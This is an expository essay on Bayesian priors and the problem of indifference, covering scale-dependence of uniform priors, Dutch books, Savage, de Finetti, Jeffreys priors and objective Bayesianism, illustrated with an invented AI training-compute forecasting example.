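# Priors as personal beliefs: the subjectivist answer to the problem of indifference, and what it asks of AI forecasts

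## Priors, credences and why a uniform distribution depends on the scale

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution a person assigns to an unknown quantity before considering a given body of evidence. Every Bayesian calculation needs one, and statisticians have long disagreed about where it should come from when there is little or no evidence to base it on. The oldest proposal is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which works well enough for coins and dice. But when a quantity can take any value in a range, such as a length or a cost, somebody must first choose the scale on which to spread the probability evenly, and different scales can give very different probabilities.

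### Credence, likelihood and Bayes's rule

*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018), written for particle physicists, distinguishes two established meanings of "probability". For a frequentist, a probability is the limiting frequency of a result in an imagined series of repetitions. A constant of nature has no useful probability in this sense, because it does not vary between repetitions. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person can have one about anything she is unsure of, including a constant of nature or an event that can happen only once. Philosophers call this a credence and express it as a number between 0 and 1.

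Bayes's rule connects credences before and after some evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with the upright bar standing for "given",

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior credence in the hypothesis. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence the person should have after learning the evidence. The denominator P(E) only ensures that the posterior credences add up to 1.

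An example from Cousins shows how strongly the posterior can depend on the prior. A theorist's model predicts that an experiment will record three events on average, and no other process can produce such events. The experiment records none. The probability of that result is about 5% if the model is true and 100% if it is false. Calculating the probability that the model is true also requires a prior. With a prior credence p in the model, the posterior is 0.05p / (1 − 0.95p). A physicist who began at 99% ends at about 83%, one who began at 50% ends just below 5%, and one who began at 1% ends at about 0.05%, although all three saw the same data and used the same likelihood. A common mistake is to read the 5% as the probability that the model is true, which does little harm to the physicist who began at 50% but badly misleads the other two.

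When the unknown quantity is continuous, each single value ordinarily has probability zero, so statisticians work with a probability density. A density is a curve over the possible values, and the area under the curve across an interval is the probability that the quantity lies in that interval. Bayes's rule has the same form for densities, with the posterior density proportional to the likelihood times the prior density.

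The likelihood, however, is not a density, as Cousins insists. The area under a likelihood curve has no meaning. The likelihood also stays the same when a physicist expresses the unknown differently, for example by using a particle's decay rate instead of its mean lifetime, because a lifetime of 2 seconds and a rate of 0.5 per second describe the same situation and give the data the same probability. A density does change, because it measures probability per unit of something, and the unit has changed. The choice of how to express an unknown quantity is called its parameterization, and it can affect the answer through the prior.

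### Indifference on two scales

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities must get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. Laplace relied on it, and Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. A card player who knows nothing about the order of a deck gives each card a 1/52 probability of being on top. Even in such simple cases, applying the rule requires knowing how to divide up the possibilities. Somebody could divide the throws of a die into "six" and "not six", claim to have no reason to favour either, and give each a probability of 1/2. We reject this because we know that the die has six similar faces, so we give equal probability to each face instead.

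A continuous quantity comes with no such list. The natural substitute is a uniform prior, also called a flat one, whose density has the same height everywhere in the range. But a density that is flat on one scale is in general not flat on another. The change-of-variables rule says how to convert between them. If y is a re-expression of x, the probability in a tiny interval must be the same under either name, so

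p(y) |dy| = p(x) |dx|.

If y is the natural logarithm of x, then dy/dx = 1/x and the rule becomes p(x) = p(y) / x. When the density is flat in log x, p(y) is constant, so the density in x is proportional to 1/x. Similarly, a density that is flat in x becomes proportional to x when we plot it against log x. Taking squares or reciprocals also makes a flat density uneven, but switching from metres to feet keeps it flat because it multiplies every value by the same number.

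An invented example shows the size of the effect. A forecaster wants to estimate how much training compute it will take for a certain AI capability to first appear. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). She thinks the answer lies between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP and has no reason to favour any part of that range. What is her probability that the capability appears below 10^29 FLOP?

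If her prior is flat in compute, the probability is the length of the lower stretch divided by the length of the whole:

(10^29 − 10^26) / (10^32 − 10^26) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

If her prior is flat in the logarithm of compute, the lower stretch covers three of the six powers of ten, so the probability is 50%. Such a prior is called log-uniform, and it gives equal probability to every tenfold range between its end points.

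| Training compute (FLOP) | Prior flat in compute | Prior flat in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.0009% | 16.7% |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 0.009% | 16.7% |
| 10^28 to 10^29 | 0.09% | 16.7% |
| 10^29 to 10^30 | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| 10^30 to 10^31 | 9% | 16.7% |
| 10^31 to 10^32 | 90% | 16.7% |

With the prior that is flat in compute, the forecaster is 90% sure that the capability will need more than 10^31 FLOP, which is a strong view even though she said she had none. Her median, the value she thinks equally likely to be too high or too low, is about 5 × 10^31. With the log-uniform prior it is 10^29, 500 times lower. The log-uniform prior looks like a strong preference for small values when we plot it on the ordinary scale, because its density, 1/(13.8x) in this example, is a million times higher at 10^26 than at 10^32.

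None of this involves a mathematical error. The change-of-variables rule preserves probabilities, so if the forecaster starts with the prior that is flat in compute and converts it correctly to the log scale, she still gets 0.1%. The two columns of the table are different priors, each uniform on a different scale. "No reason to favour any part of the range" describes both equally well, and the principle of indifference gives no further basis for choosing between them.

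A logarithmic scale may be the right one for a quantity that spans six powers of ten, but anyone who argues for it is relying on some idea of how capabilities depend on compute. The principle of indifference was supposed to apply when we have no such reason to prefer one scale over another.

Insisting on a uniform prior does not help much either. As Cousins points out, any prior over a continuous quantity is flat on some scale, which can be found by using the prior's own cumulative probability as the scale. A forecaster whose credence peaks sharply around 10^28 FLOP could stretch the axis near the peak, squeeze it elsewhere, and truthfully call the result uniform. Asking for someone's prior therefore amounts to asking on which scale it is flat, and Cousins sees no general reason why that should be the scale in which the quantity happened to be written down. He calls the habit of assuming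 so thoughtless and reports that it is common among his fellow physicists.

Evidence can narrow the gap between two such priors, and sometimes close it. But before the evidence arrives, the forecaster has to choose 0.1%, 50% or some other probability.

### Betting odds and coherence

If a credence is a degree of belief, the usual way to give the number a meaning is through a bet. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), a person whose credence in a claim is X/Y should consider X dollars a fair price for a bet that pays Y dollars if the claim is true. For a bet that pays $100 if the capability appears below 10^29 FLOP, the fair price is 10 cents for a forecaster whose prior is uniform in compute and $50 for one whose prior is log-uniform.

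"Fair" here means that the person would take either side of the bet. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain why this matters with a bettor called John, whose credence in some election result is 25%. John would gladly pay $10 for the chance to win $100, so his paying $10 reveals little about what he believes. Suppose instead that John names a price and his opponent Patrick can then swap their roles. If John names $10, he may end up receiving $10 and owing $100 if the event occurs, which he considers a bad deal. He is indifferent to the swap only at $25. This idealized set-up assumes that the sums are small relative to John's wealth, that he does not mind whether he is buyer or seller, and that he has a precise price in mind.

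Betting prices also show how one person's credences can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose our forecaster chooses a scale separately for each question. Asked whether the capability will appear below 10^29 FLOP, she thinks in powers of ten and answers 50%. Asked whether it will appear at 10^29 FLOP or above, she thinks in plain FLOP and answers 99.9%. A bookmaker can now sell her two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $100 if they win. She considers $50 and $99.90 fair prices, so she pays $149.90 in total. Exactly one bet will win, so she gets back $100 and loses $49.90 either way. If she instead uses plain FLOP for the lower range and powers of ten for the upper, her answers are 0.1% and 50%, and the bookmaker buys both bets from her for $50.10 and collects $100.

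A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is a Dutch book. De Finetti called credences incoherent if they are open to a Dutch book and coherent if they are not. The forecaster's credences are incoherent because exactly one of the two outcomes must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem that if a person's betting odds break the laws of probability, somebody can construct a set of bets at those odds that guarantees a loss to one side. These laws are that no probability is negative, that a logical certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible claims add. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, no finite set of bets at a person's odds guarantees a loss if those odds obey the laws.

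The converse matters most for the compute example because it implies that both priors are coherent. A forecaster can assign either 0.1% and 99.9% or 50% and 50% without being open to a Dutch book, but one who switches between the two priors is open to one.

Philosophers dispute how much a Dutch book proves. Nobody is obliged to bet, and a person with incoherent credences may never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek has also pointed out that the same incoherent odds that allow a sure loss allow a sure gain if somebody offers the bets in the opposite direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he shows that the argument survives if people accept bets they regard as favourable as well as those they regard as merely fair. Another difficulty is that coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, yet it seems reasonable for a person to be half sure of a complicated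 statement before working out whether it is a theorem. Ramsey, who first mentioned the argument in passing in "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the bets only make the inconsistency visible. The scale-switching forecaster is a good example, because her first answer commits her to valuing the bet on the upper stretch at $50 and her second commits her to paying $99.90 for it.

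### What Savage added

The argument from bets measures belief in money and assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. Ramsey's and de Finetti's successors wanted to avoid that assumption. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), L. J. Savage started from a person's preferences among courses of action and derived from them both her probabilities and the value she places on outcomes.

Savage used seven axioms, which Pawitan and Lee illustrate with horse races. The first is that a person can rank any two options and that her rankings do not form a cycle. The second, the sure-thing principle, is that she ignores whatever two options have in common: if she prefers a $100 bet on horse B to a $100 bet on horse A, she must keep that preference when both bets also pay $100 if horse C wins. The next two separate belief from value. Her choice of horse must not depend on the size of the prize,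 and how much she likes a prize must not depend on which horse wins it. The fifth requires only that she prefer some outcome to another. These five are enough to rank events as more or less probable. The sixth requires, in effect, that the possibilities can be divided into parts too small to change any preference, which allows the ranking to be turned into numbers. The seventh extends the result to options with infinitely many possible outcomes.

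According to the theorem, a person whose preferences satisfy the seven axioms behaves as if she had one probability distribution and one scale of value, and chose the option with the highest expected value. Her distribution is unique only given her preferences, so someone with other preferences can satisfy every axiom and have a different distribution. The axioms don't favour one horse over another, or one scale for measuring compute over another.

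Savage's own choices show how the axioms constrain a person. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented two choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Like most people, Savage preferred the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. When Savage saw this, he reversed his second preference and described the change as correcting an error. Pawitan and Lee ask why he did not reverse the first instead, since the principle requires only that the two preferences be consistent and doesn't determine which one to change.

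### Two camps

All Bayesians accept Bayes's rule, and nearly all accept coherence. They disagree about whether the evidence, or its absence, determines a single correct prior.

A subjectivist holds that probabilities are personal credences, that coherence is the main demand on them, and that two people with the same evidence can hold different priors without either having made a mistake. Savage called this position "personalistic". An objective Bayesian holds that the prior should be fixed by rules or conventions that do not depend on personal opinion. The principle of indifference is the simplest such rule. Later objective Bayesians have proposed more elaborate ones, largely because a distribution that is uniform on one scale may not be uniform on another.

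*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) distinguishes radical from moderate subjectivists. Moderates require coherence and also the Principal Principle, under which a person who knows the objective chance of an event, such as 1/2 for heads on a fair coin, should match her credence to it. They still reject the principle of indifference. Hawthorne and colleagues argued in 2015 that this middle position is unstable because the Principal Principle itself entails indifference. If they were right, a subjectivist would have to either stop matching her credences to known chances or accept the principle of indifference. The 2017 paper replies that the entailment fails.

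Cousins knows of no justification, in modern subjective or objective Bayesian theory, for a prior that is uniform in an arbitrary variable. De Finetti went further and argued that a uniform prior is an opinion like any other. An objective Bayesian must therefore give the forecaster with a range from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP a rule for choosing the scale, and the rule must not rest on anybody's hunch about AI. A subjectivist needs no such rule and lets her answer 0.1%, 50% or some other number, provided that it is what she believes and it fits with her other credences.

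## Why a uniform prior is an opinion

The classic statement of the subjectivist view of uniform priors is a paragraph in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951) that replies to the British statistician M. G. Kendall. Kendall thought that people rarely, if ever, lack all knowledge of the prior probabilities, but that if they did, the only possible rule would be to give every possibility the same probability. De Finetti agreed that this rarely happens, so long as the probabilities are a person's own credences, but he thought Kendall's rule was a very strange idea.

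### From a flat curve to a list of bets

De Finetti is brief and leaves the link with betting to a later part of the paper. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every interval of the unknown quantity, so anyone who adopts one as her belief commits herself to betting odds on each interval. The forecaster whose prior is flat in compute between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP has to regard 9 to 1 as fair odds that the capability will need more than 10^31 FLOP, and about 1,000 to 1 as fair odds against its appearing below 10^29.

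Someone who really has no opinion on the matter isn't committed to 9 to 1 or any other odds, so she can turn down both sides of the bet without contradicting her beliefs. The uniform prior therefore describes the forecaster's state of mind but not hers.

The same steps would show that a log-uniform prior or a bell curve is an opinion. De Finetti claimed only that a uniform distribution is as specific a belief as any other fully specified distribution. He did not object to people adopting a prior because they find a formal property attractive. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had derived equal probabilities from the structure of sentences, and a writer named Dumas had derived particular distributions from invariance. De Finetti found such work interesting and accepted that it might reasonably persuade someone, but anyone it persuades has still chosen an opinion, as subjective as any other.

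He illustrates the point with a thermometer. Not knowing the temperature outside is different from believing that it is zero degrees, because somebody who believes it is zero will put on a coat. Zero is also an arbitrary way to record ignorance, though it may look natural, as a flat line does for a prior. Zero Celsius is 32 Fahrenheit, and zero Fahrenheit is about −18 Celsius, so two people who both write "zero" may have written down different beliefs. De Finetti sees the same arbitrariness in uniform priors. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a prior that is flat in Celsius is also flat in Fahrenheit.

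### Two opinions that disagree

If de Finetti is right, the conflict between scales is not a paradox. It arises because the principle of indifference derives both 0.1% and 50% from the same lack of reasons, and de Finetti denies that a lack of reasons gives either number. A uniform prior in x and a uniform prior in log x are two opinions, and people who hold them disagree as people do about an election. They can even bet with each other, since at any price between 10 cents and $50, the forecaster with the log-uniform prior will buy the $100 bet on a capability below 10^29 FLOP and the other will sell it.

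De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, warned that the word "uniform" conveys nothing natural or significant. Like Cousins, he noted that every prior is uniform on some scale. He added that every prior is also normal (bell-shaped) on some scale, so there is as good a case for treating the normal distribution as neutral. He thought simple distributions were fairly harmless only when they tidy up a person's beliefs without changing their general character.

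### Savage on "knowing nothing"

In a lecture in London in July 1959, Savage questioned whether anyone is ever in the state that the uniform prior is supposed to describe. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) contains the lecture and the discussion that followed. The statistician R. A. Fisher had recommended one kind of method for cases where we know "nothing" and another for cases where we have usable prior probabilities. Savage replied that nobody had satisfactorily defined "know nothing". He also thought that people who say they know nothing are usually mistaken. For example, someone who claims to have no idea what a potato weighs could still put sensible postage on it.

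Savage also criticized the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who held that a person who knows nothing about a weight should give it a literally constant prior density. Savage objected that such a distribution is not anybody's initial opinion, and surely not one that everybody ought to hold. He did not think the usual objection was very important, which is that a constant density over an infinite line has an infinite area under it, so the probabilities cannot add up to 1. Mathematicians can define a uniform distribution on the whole line if they require probabilities to add only for finitely many intervals at a time.

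A distribution spread evenly over an infinite line gives probability zero to every bounded interval, however long. Someone who held this distribution for the weight of a potato would bet at any odds that the weight does not lie between zero and the weight of the Earth.

De Finetti's view that the uniform prior is an opinion is compatible with Savage's that it is nobody's opinion. A flat prior over a bounded range, such as 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP, is an opinion somebody could hold, though many who write it down would balk at the 9 to 1 odds it gives on a value above 10^31. If we extend the range without limit, the prior is still definite, but it's hard to imagine anyone believing it.

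Savage accepted flat priors that a person actually believes. In the discussion he considered how to estimate a variance, the usual measure of how widely measurements scatter. He said one might feel that the smooth function is the variance multiplied by its prior density. By the change-of-variables rule, that product is the density of the logarithm of the variance, so a person who feels this way has an opinion that is roughly flat on the logarithmic scale. Jeffreys took the logarithm of the variance to be uniform as a matter of policy, whereas Savage treated much the same curve as a feeling that some people might have about a particular problem.

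### Does everyone have a prior to report?

Subjectivists argue that ignorance does not single out a uniform prior, and this is hard to fault. They say the forecaster should instead report her own prior, which assumes that she has one. De Finetti took this for granted, writing that a prior probability expresses one's own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself". This assumption is the weakest point in the subjectivist position, and Savage conceded much of the problem with it.

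In the London lecture, Savage said that the concept of subjective probability has serious defects, chiefly vagueness and a temptation to dishonesty. It is hard to fix the odds you would offer that a keg of nails meets an industrial standard, or that thick dust covers the moon, he said, just as it is hard to name the price at which you would sell your car. Once you learn the facts, it is even harder to say honestly what you would have bet. Savage thought that anyone could in principle ask herself how she would bet on the velocity of neon light in beer, but that no one was prepared to do so with much precision.

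Savage went further in a 1967 paper on the difficulties of his own theory. *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (園, 2001) reproduces that paper with a commentary in Japanese. Savage observes that people are unsure even whether they would rather have $10 or a pair of theatre tickets, which challenges the first of his seven axioms, the one about ranking options. They also cannot be confident of having found the best wording for a ten-word telegram, although the number of possible telegrams is finite. Savage concluded that the theory is approximately valid, but he asked whether anyone could give "almost valid" a rigorous meaning and left the question open.

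The statistician Andrew Gelman, himself a Bayesian, was harsher in a February 2012 blog post. Nobody thinks a person could absorb a whole data set and write down her posterior by introspection. Gelman finds it just as silly to think she could write down her prior that way, except in special cases such as coin flips, where physical principles determine the distribution. One reader replied that the two tasks differ because people are bad at mathematics. He could recognize two long numbers, he said, but would not care to raise one to the power of the other in his head. We have Bayes's rule because we cannot do such sums unaided, so the reply is fair, but it helps a follower of de Finetti less than it seems to. De Finetti insisted in 1974 that priors and posteriors differ only in the moment and the state of information to which they refer. Today's prior is then the posterior from everything the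 person has learned so far, and if she cannot produce a posterior by introspection, it is unclear how she came by the prior.

Another of Gelman's readers offered a prior for the length of his car. He knew the car was longer than himself and shorter than his garage, so between about 6 and 20 feet, and he chose a normal distribution with a mean of 13 feet and a standard deviation of 7. A critic pointed out that this curve puts about 30% of the probability on lengths the owner considered practically impossible. The owner defended it as good enough for his purpose. It may have been, but it did not match what he believed, even about something as familiar as his own car.

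Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, grants that a person can find a reasonable prior for one parameter in a bounded range. He is concerned with models that have thousands of parameters, often more than there are observations. If the parameters seem similar and unrelated, and the statistician's prior therefore treats them as independent, she becomes almost certain about their averages. Suppose there are 1,000 parameters, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The average of the first 500 then has a prior standard deviation of only 0.013, so she must be about 95% sure that it lies between 0.475 and 0.525. A gap of 0.2 between the averages of the two halves would be about 11 standard deviations from the expected gap of zero. Ritov asks whether we are really committed to such implications.

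His example supports de Finetti's argument, because it shows that a thousand flat curves that look harmless can amount to a strong opinion. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to write down what she believes. A subjectivist can reply that someone who would not be astonished by a gap between the halves never believed in independence, and should have chosen another prior. De Finetti had a weaker assumption for related cases, partial exchangeability, under which order makes no difference within a group of trials but the groups may differ from each other. Anyone using it must first think of the groups, though, and there are far more ways to divide a thousand parameters than she could check. The reply works in principle, but I don't expect it to help with many actual priors of this size. The forecaster with a single compute threshold, however, has the kind of problem for which Ritov thinks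 a reasonable prior is possible.

### Drawing out a number

Subjectivists do not claim that introspection is exact. De Finetti called overly precise estimates silly but valued rough ones, such as 20–30%, or between one in ten million and one in a million. If a person cannot name any figure, one can be found indirectly. De Finetti repeats a story from the statistician D. V. Lindley about a chemical engineer who would not put a number on the chance that his process would fail, although he knew what a failure would cost. Lindley asked what he would pay for a device that guaranteed the process would work. The engineer laughed at $10,000, considered $1,000 more seriously, and after some bargaining settled on $750. Dividing $750 by the cost of a failure gives his probability of failure, which would be 1% if a failure cost $75,000.

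I. J. Good, who took part in the discussion that Savage and colleagues published, preferred to use Bayes's rule backwards. If somebody guessed forty cards in a row correctly, and each card had five equally likely forms, the probability of doing so by luck would be 5^−40, or about 1 in 10^28. If this would convince you that the person has extrasensory perception, your prior credence in it must be greater than roughly 5^−40, and you have learned this about your own beliefs without running the experiment. C. B. Winsten objected that such a number is only a weight that summarizes how a person reads evidence, and should not be called a prior probability. Savage thought it was the same kind of probability, since a consistent person can argue in either direction.

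Both methods yield a number, but it's not obvious that the number existed before they were used. With a different bargainer, the engineer might have settled on $600.

Savage's main reply was that a person's choice commits her to a number, even if none existed beforehand. E. S. Pearson had complained that people find it hard in practice to say how they would trade one kind of error against another, and Savage answered that "the difficulty of a choice does not make it escapable". The person they had in mind must decide between two hypotheses and can lower her risk of wrongly rejecting one only by raising her risk of wrongly rejecting the other. If she is indifferent between two tests with different error rates, she should not mind letting a coin toss choose between them. The toss is in effect a third test, with error rates halfway between those of the other two, and tosses with other odds give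 the other combinations on the line between them. Savage extended this reasoning to conclude that a coherent person exchanges one risk for the other at a constant rate, which reflects her prior odds on the hypotheses and how bad each error would be. Her choice of test implies such a rate, and she often needs to know it only to within a factor of 5, 10 or even 100.

De Finetti makes a similar point with a theorem of Abraham Wald's. A decision rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in some cases. Wald showed that, roughly, the admissible rules are those that maximize expected utility under some prior. A statistician who refuses to state a prior therefore either uses an inadmissible rule or, as de Finetti puts it, blindly adopts the opinion of a nameless "Mr Somebody" to avoid responsibility for a choice of her own.

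Ritov does not dispute the theorem but denies that it justifies the subjectivist position. In most of his examples, the priors that give good results cannot represent consistent beliefs about the parameters, partly because they depend on the quantity of interest and on the penalty for error. De Finetti held that the initial opinion must not change with the losses at stake, so he could not have called these priors opinions.

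The replies show that a coherent person who has to act will act as if she had a prior, but not that she had it before she acted. If our forecaster refuses to pay $20 for the $100 bet, we may infer a probability of at most 20%, yet on another day she might have accepted without having changed her mind about anything. This may not matter much to someone who only needs a decision, but it matters more for a published forecast, because readers will take the distribution as a record of what its author thought.

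### Weak opinions as sets of distributions

One response to vagueness is to stop requiring a single probability distribution. Savage noted in 1967 that some theorists had tried to build vagueness into the theory, while others believed that vagueness by its nature cannot be formalized. 園 mentions attempts to represent vagueness by a set of probability distributions, but also doubts that any formal treatment can succeed.

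Suppose the forecaster cannot decide between the prior that is flat in compute and the log-uniform one. We can describe her beliefs by a set that contains both priors and every weighted average of the two. Her probability that the capability appears below 10^29 FLOP then ranges from 0.1% to 50%. She will buy the $100 bet for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than $50, and at prices in between she may decline to do either. This drops the assumption that she has one price at which she would both buy and sell, but it describes a hesitant person better than either prior alone.

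Sets of priors already appear in de Finetti's 1951 paper, where each prior is the opinion of a different person. He calls one decision rule better than another for the whole group if every member expects a smaller loss from it. One undecided person can apply the same test to her own set of priors, acting only when one option has the smallest expected loss under all of them. Often no option will pass this test, and she may have to act anyway, so Savage's remark about inescapable choices still applies.

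The critics seem to be right that some people have no precise prior, and that asking them more carefully may only lead them to make one up. A subjectivist who accepts "20–30%" as an answer need not concede the case for sets of priors, because de Finetti could treat the range as an imprecise report of a single credence. But that reply assumes the person has a single credence to report, which the theatre-ticket example makes doubtful.

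A forecaster who represents having no opinion with the set of all distributions between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP cannot learn from fallible evidence. The set favours no scale and allows any probability from 0 to 1 for every interval within the range. But for each possible value, it includes a distribution that gives that value probability 1, and evidence cannot change that distribution unless it rules the value out. After any amount of fallible evidence, the probabilities therefore still run from 0 to 1. To learn, she must leave some distributions out, and choosing which ones requires a judgement about AI and compute. The smaller set still expresses an opinion, though it can be a much weaker one than a single flat prior expresses.

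## Whether a prior can be a convention instead of a belief

Many statisticians use priors that they don't believe and have never claimed to believe. Gelman gives an example in *What is a prior distribution?* (2012). A person steps on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, and she gives her weight a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. As a belief, this prior would be absurd, because she would be 50% sure that her weight is negative and about 16% sure that it exceeds ten tonnes. But it does no harm, because if the scale shows 70 kg, the prior shifts her estimate by only seven millionths of a gram.

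De Finetti argued that anyone who adopts a distribution as her belief commits to betting at its odds. The person on the scale adopted her distribution only to get an answer and would refuse to bet on it. If many priors used in practice are like this, "every prior is somebody's opinion" is a poor description of what statisticians do. The forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over compute, or over its logarithm, could then say that she too is following a convention.

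### From ignorance to international agreement

Harold Jeffreys, whom Savage criticized for representing ignorance by a constant density, came to defend priors in much this way. Kass and Wasserman (1996) trace how his view changed in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. In 1931 Jeffreys held that a proposition has exactly one probability on a given set of data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong, as she would be about a point of logic. He also believed that inquiry has an initial stage at which the investigator has no opinion, and that competing hypotheses should then get equal probabilities.

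Jeffreys kept the initial stage but gave up the claim that only one prior could be correct. In 1955 he wrote that there might be many equally good methods of choosing a prior, and that if so, scientists could pick one by international agreement, as they had done with units of measurement. In later editions of his *Theory of Probability*, he remarked that "in a different world" the International Research Council would decide. In 1963 he answered Savage's complaint that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" by asking, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman take him to mean that conventional rules are enough without a definition. But he did not think just any convention would do, and he kept looking for the best rule for each kind of problem.

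A convention does not describe anyone's state of mind, so de Finetti's argument does not refute it. But the comparison with units is misleading, because an engineer who converts correctly between metres and feet builds the same bridge either way, whereas no conversion turns the forecaster's 0.1% into 50%. If everyone agreed to use one of these priors, their forecasts would be easier to compare, but nobody would know any more about how much compute the capability needs.

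### A rule that survives a change of scale

Jeffreys did have a way to stop the answer from depending on the parameterization. The general rule that he proposed in 1946 starts from a data model, which gives the probability of each possible observation for each value of the unknown quantity θ. From the model one calculates the Fisher information I(θ), a measure of how well an observation can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. The calculation takes the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood with respect to θ, squares it, and averages the result over the observations that the model predicts for that θ. The prior density is then proportional to the square root:

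p(θ) ∝ √I(θ).

Suppose a physicist times how long an unstable particle survives and wants to estimate its mean lifetime τ. The density of a survival time t is (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). The logarithm of this is −ln τ − t/τ, and its slope with respect to τ is (t − τ)/τ². The average of (t − τ)² is the variance of the survival time, which is τ² in this model. Therefore

I(τ) = τ²/τ⁴ = 1/τ²,

and the prior is proportional to 1/τ.

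A colleague works with the decay rate λ = 1/τ instead. Her density for the same survival time is λe^(−λt), the slope of its logarithm is 1/λ − t, and the average square of the slope is 1/λ². Her prior is proportional to the square root of that average, 1/λ. To convert the first physicist's prior to the rate scale, we replace 1/τ by λ and multiply by |dτ/dλ| = 1/λ². The result is also 1/λ, so the two physicists agree. If both had used flat priors, they would have disagreed, because a prior that is flat in τ becomes proportional to 1/λ² on the rate scale.

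The same thing happens in other models. Re-expressing θ as φ multiplies the slope by dθ/dφ and the information by its square. Taking the square root leaves a factor of |dθ/dφ|, which is the factor the change-of-variables rule requires.

The physicists' prior is log-uniform once two end points are added. The forecaster can't justify a log-uniform prior for compute in the same way, because she lacks a data model like theirs. If she expects her evidence to be estimates of the threshold that are typically wrong by a fixed number of FLOP, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior that is flat in compute. If she expects them to be wrong by a fixed factor, such as three, it gives a log-uniform prior. She therefore still has to choose a scale, for the errors instead of for the prior.

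The rule's dependence on the model causes trouble even when the model is uncontroversial. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 12 tosses. If the experimenter had planned to toss it 12 times, the rule gives the probability of heads, p, a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the posterior mean is 0.27. If she had planned to stop at the third head, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), and the posterior mean is 0.24. The two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, so a subjectivist would ask why her opinion of the coin should depend on when she planned to stop.

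The general rule can also conflict with Jeffreys's earlier rules, which depended only on a quantity's range. They gave a constant density to a quantity that lies in a bounded interval or can be any number, and a density of 1/x to one that can be any positive number. For normally distributed measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the earlier rules give 1/σ, but the general rule gives 1/σ². Jeffreys rejected 1/σ² because, under the general rule, a statistician who used 30 measurements to estimate ten means would be no less sure of each than if she had used them to estimate only one. He therefore treated means separately from the other unknowns, which restores 1/σ. This was a sensible repair, but he needed his own judgement to see that the rule had gone wrong. The earlier rules don't help the forecaster either. Her range is bounded, which suggests a constant density and an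 answer of 0.1%, but compute is also a positive quantity, which suggests 1/x and an answer of 50%.

Kass and Wasserman survey many other rules. One of them, maximum entropy, chooses the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the known constraints. They describe an example from Teddy Seidenfeld in which this rule conflicts with Bayes's rule. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. Suppose we then learn that a roll was odd. Bayes's rule gives 1/3 each to 1, 3 and 5, but maximizing entropy again under both constraints gives about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. Anyone who wants a convention must therefore also choose among the rules. Kass and Wasserman conclude that Jeffreys's rules and their variants are reasonable for large samples, but that trusting any default is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number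 of unknowns.

### Berger's case for objective priors

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a debate between James Berger and Michael Goldstein. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger does not expect anyone to find a completely coherent objective method for learning from data. He thinks statisticians can often find the best way to communicate uncertainty in a specific kind of problem. For other problems, including most model comparisons, he would settle for a convention.

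His reasons are largely practical. Elicitation, a structured procedure for turning a person's judgement into a probability distribution, is slow and expensive. Berger once worked on a fuel-economy analysis with about 3,000 unknowns, some with effectively no data, so his team had to elicit priors from engineers. At first the engineers were so overconfident that their distributions almost never overlapped. Regulators have another reason to avoid personal priors, because most of the scientists testing a new drug work for the company that wants to sell it.

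Berger also argues that good performance can justify a conventional prior. In 1999 a psychiatrist, Mossman, asked him how to find an interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. That probability depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often it gives a false alarm. Berger told him to put a Jeffreys prior on each of these three proportions, draw 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, calculate the probability from each set, and take the middle 95% of the results. They then tested the method on simulated data, with 20 observations for each proportion. An ideal 95% interval misses the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. In one case, where half the population had the disease, their interval missed 2.8% of the time on one side and 2.4% on the other, compared with 0.04% and 4.4% for a standard method based on log odds.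 Mossman did not need to believe the priors to benefit from this. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is objective*, argues that good performance of this kind is what makes a Bayesian procedure objective.

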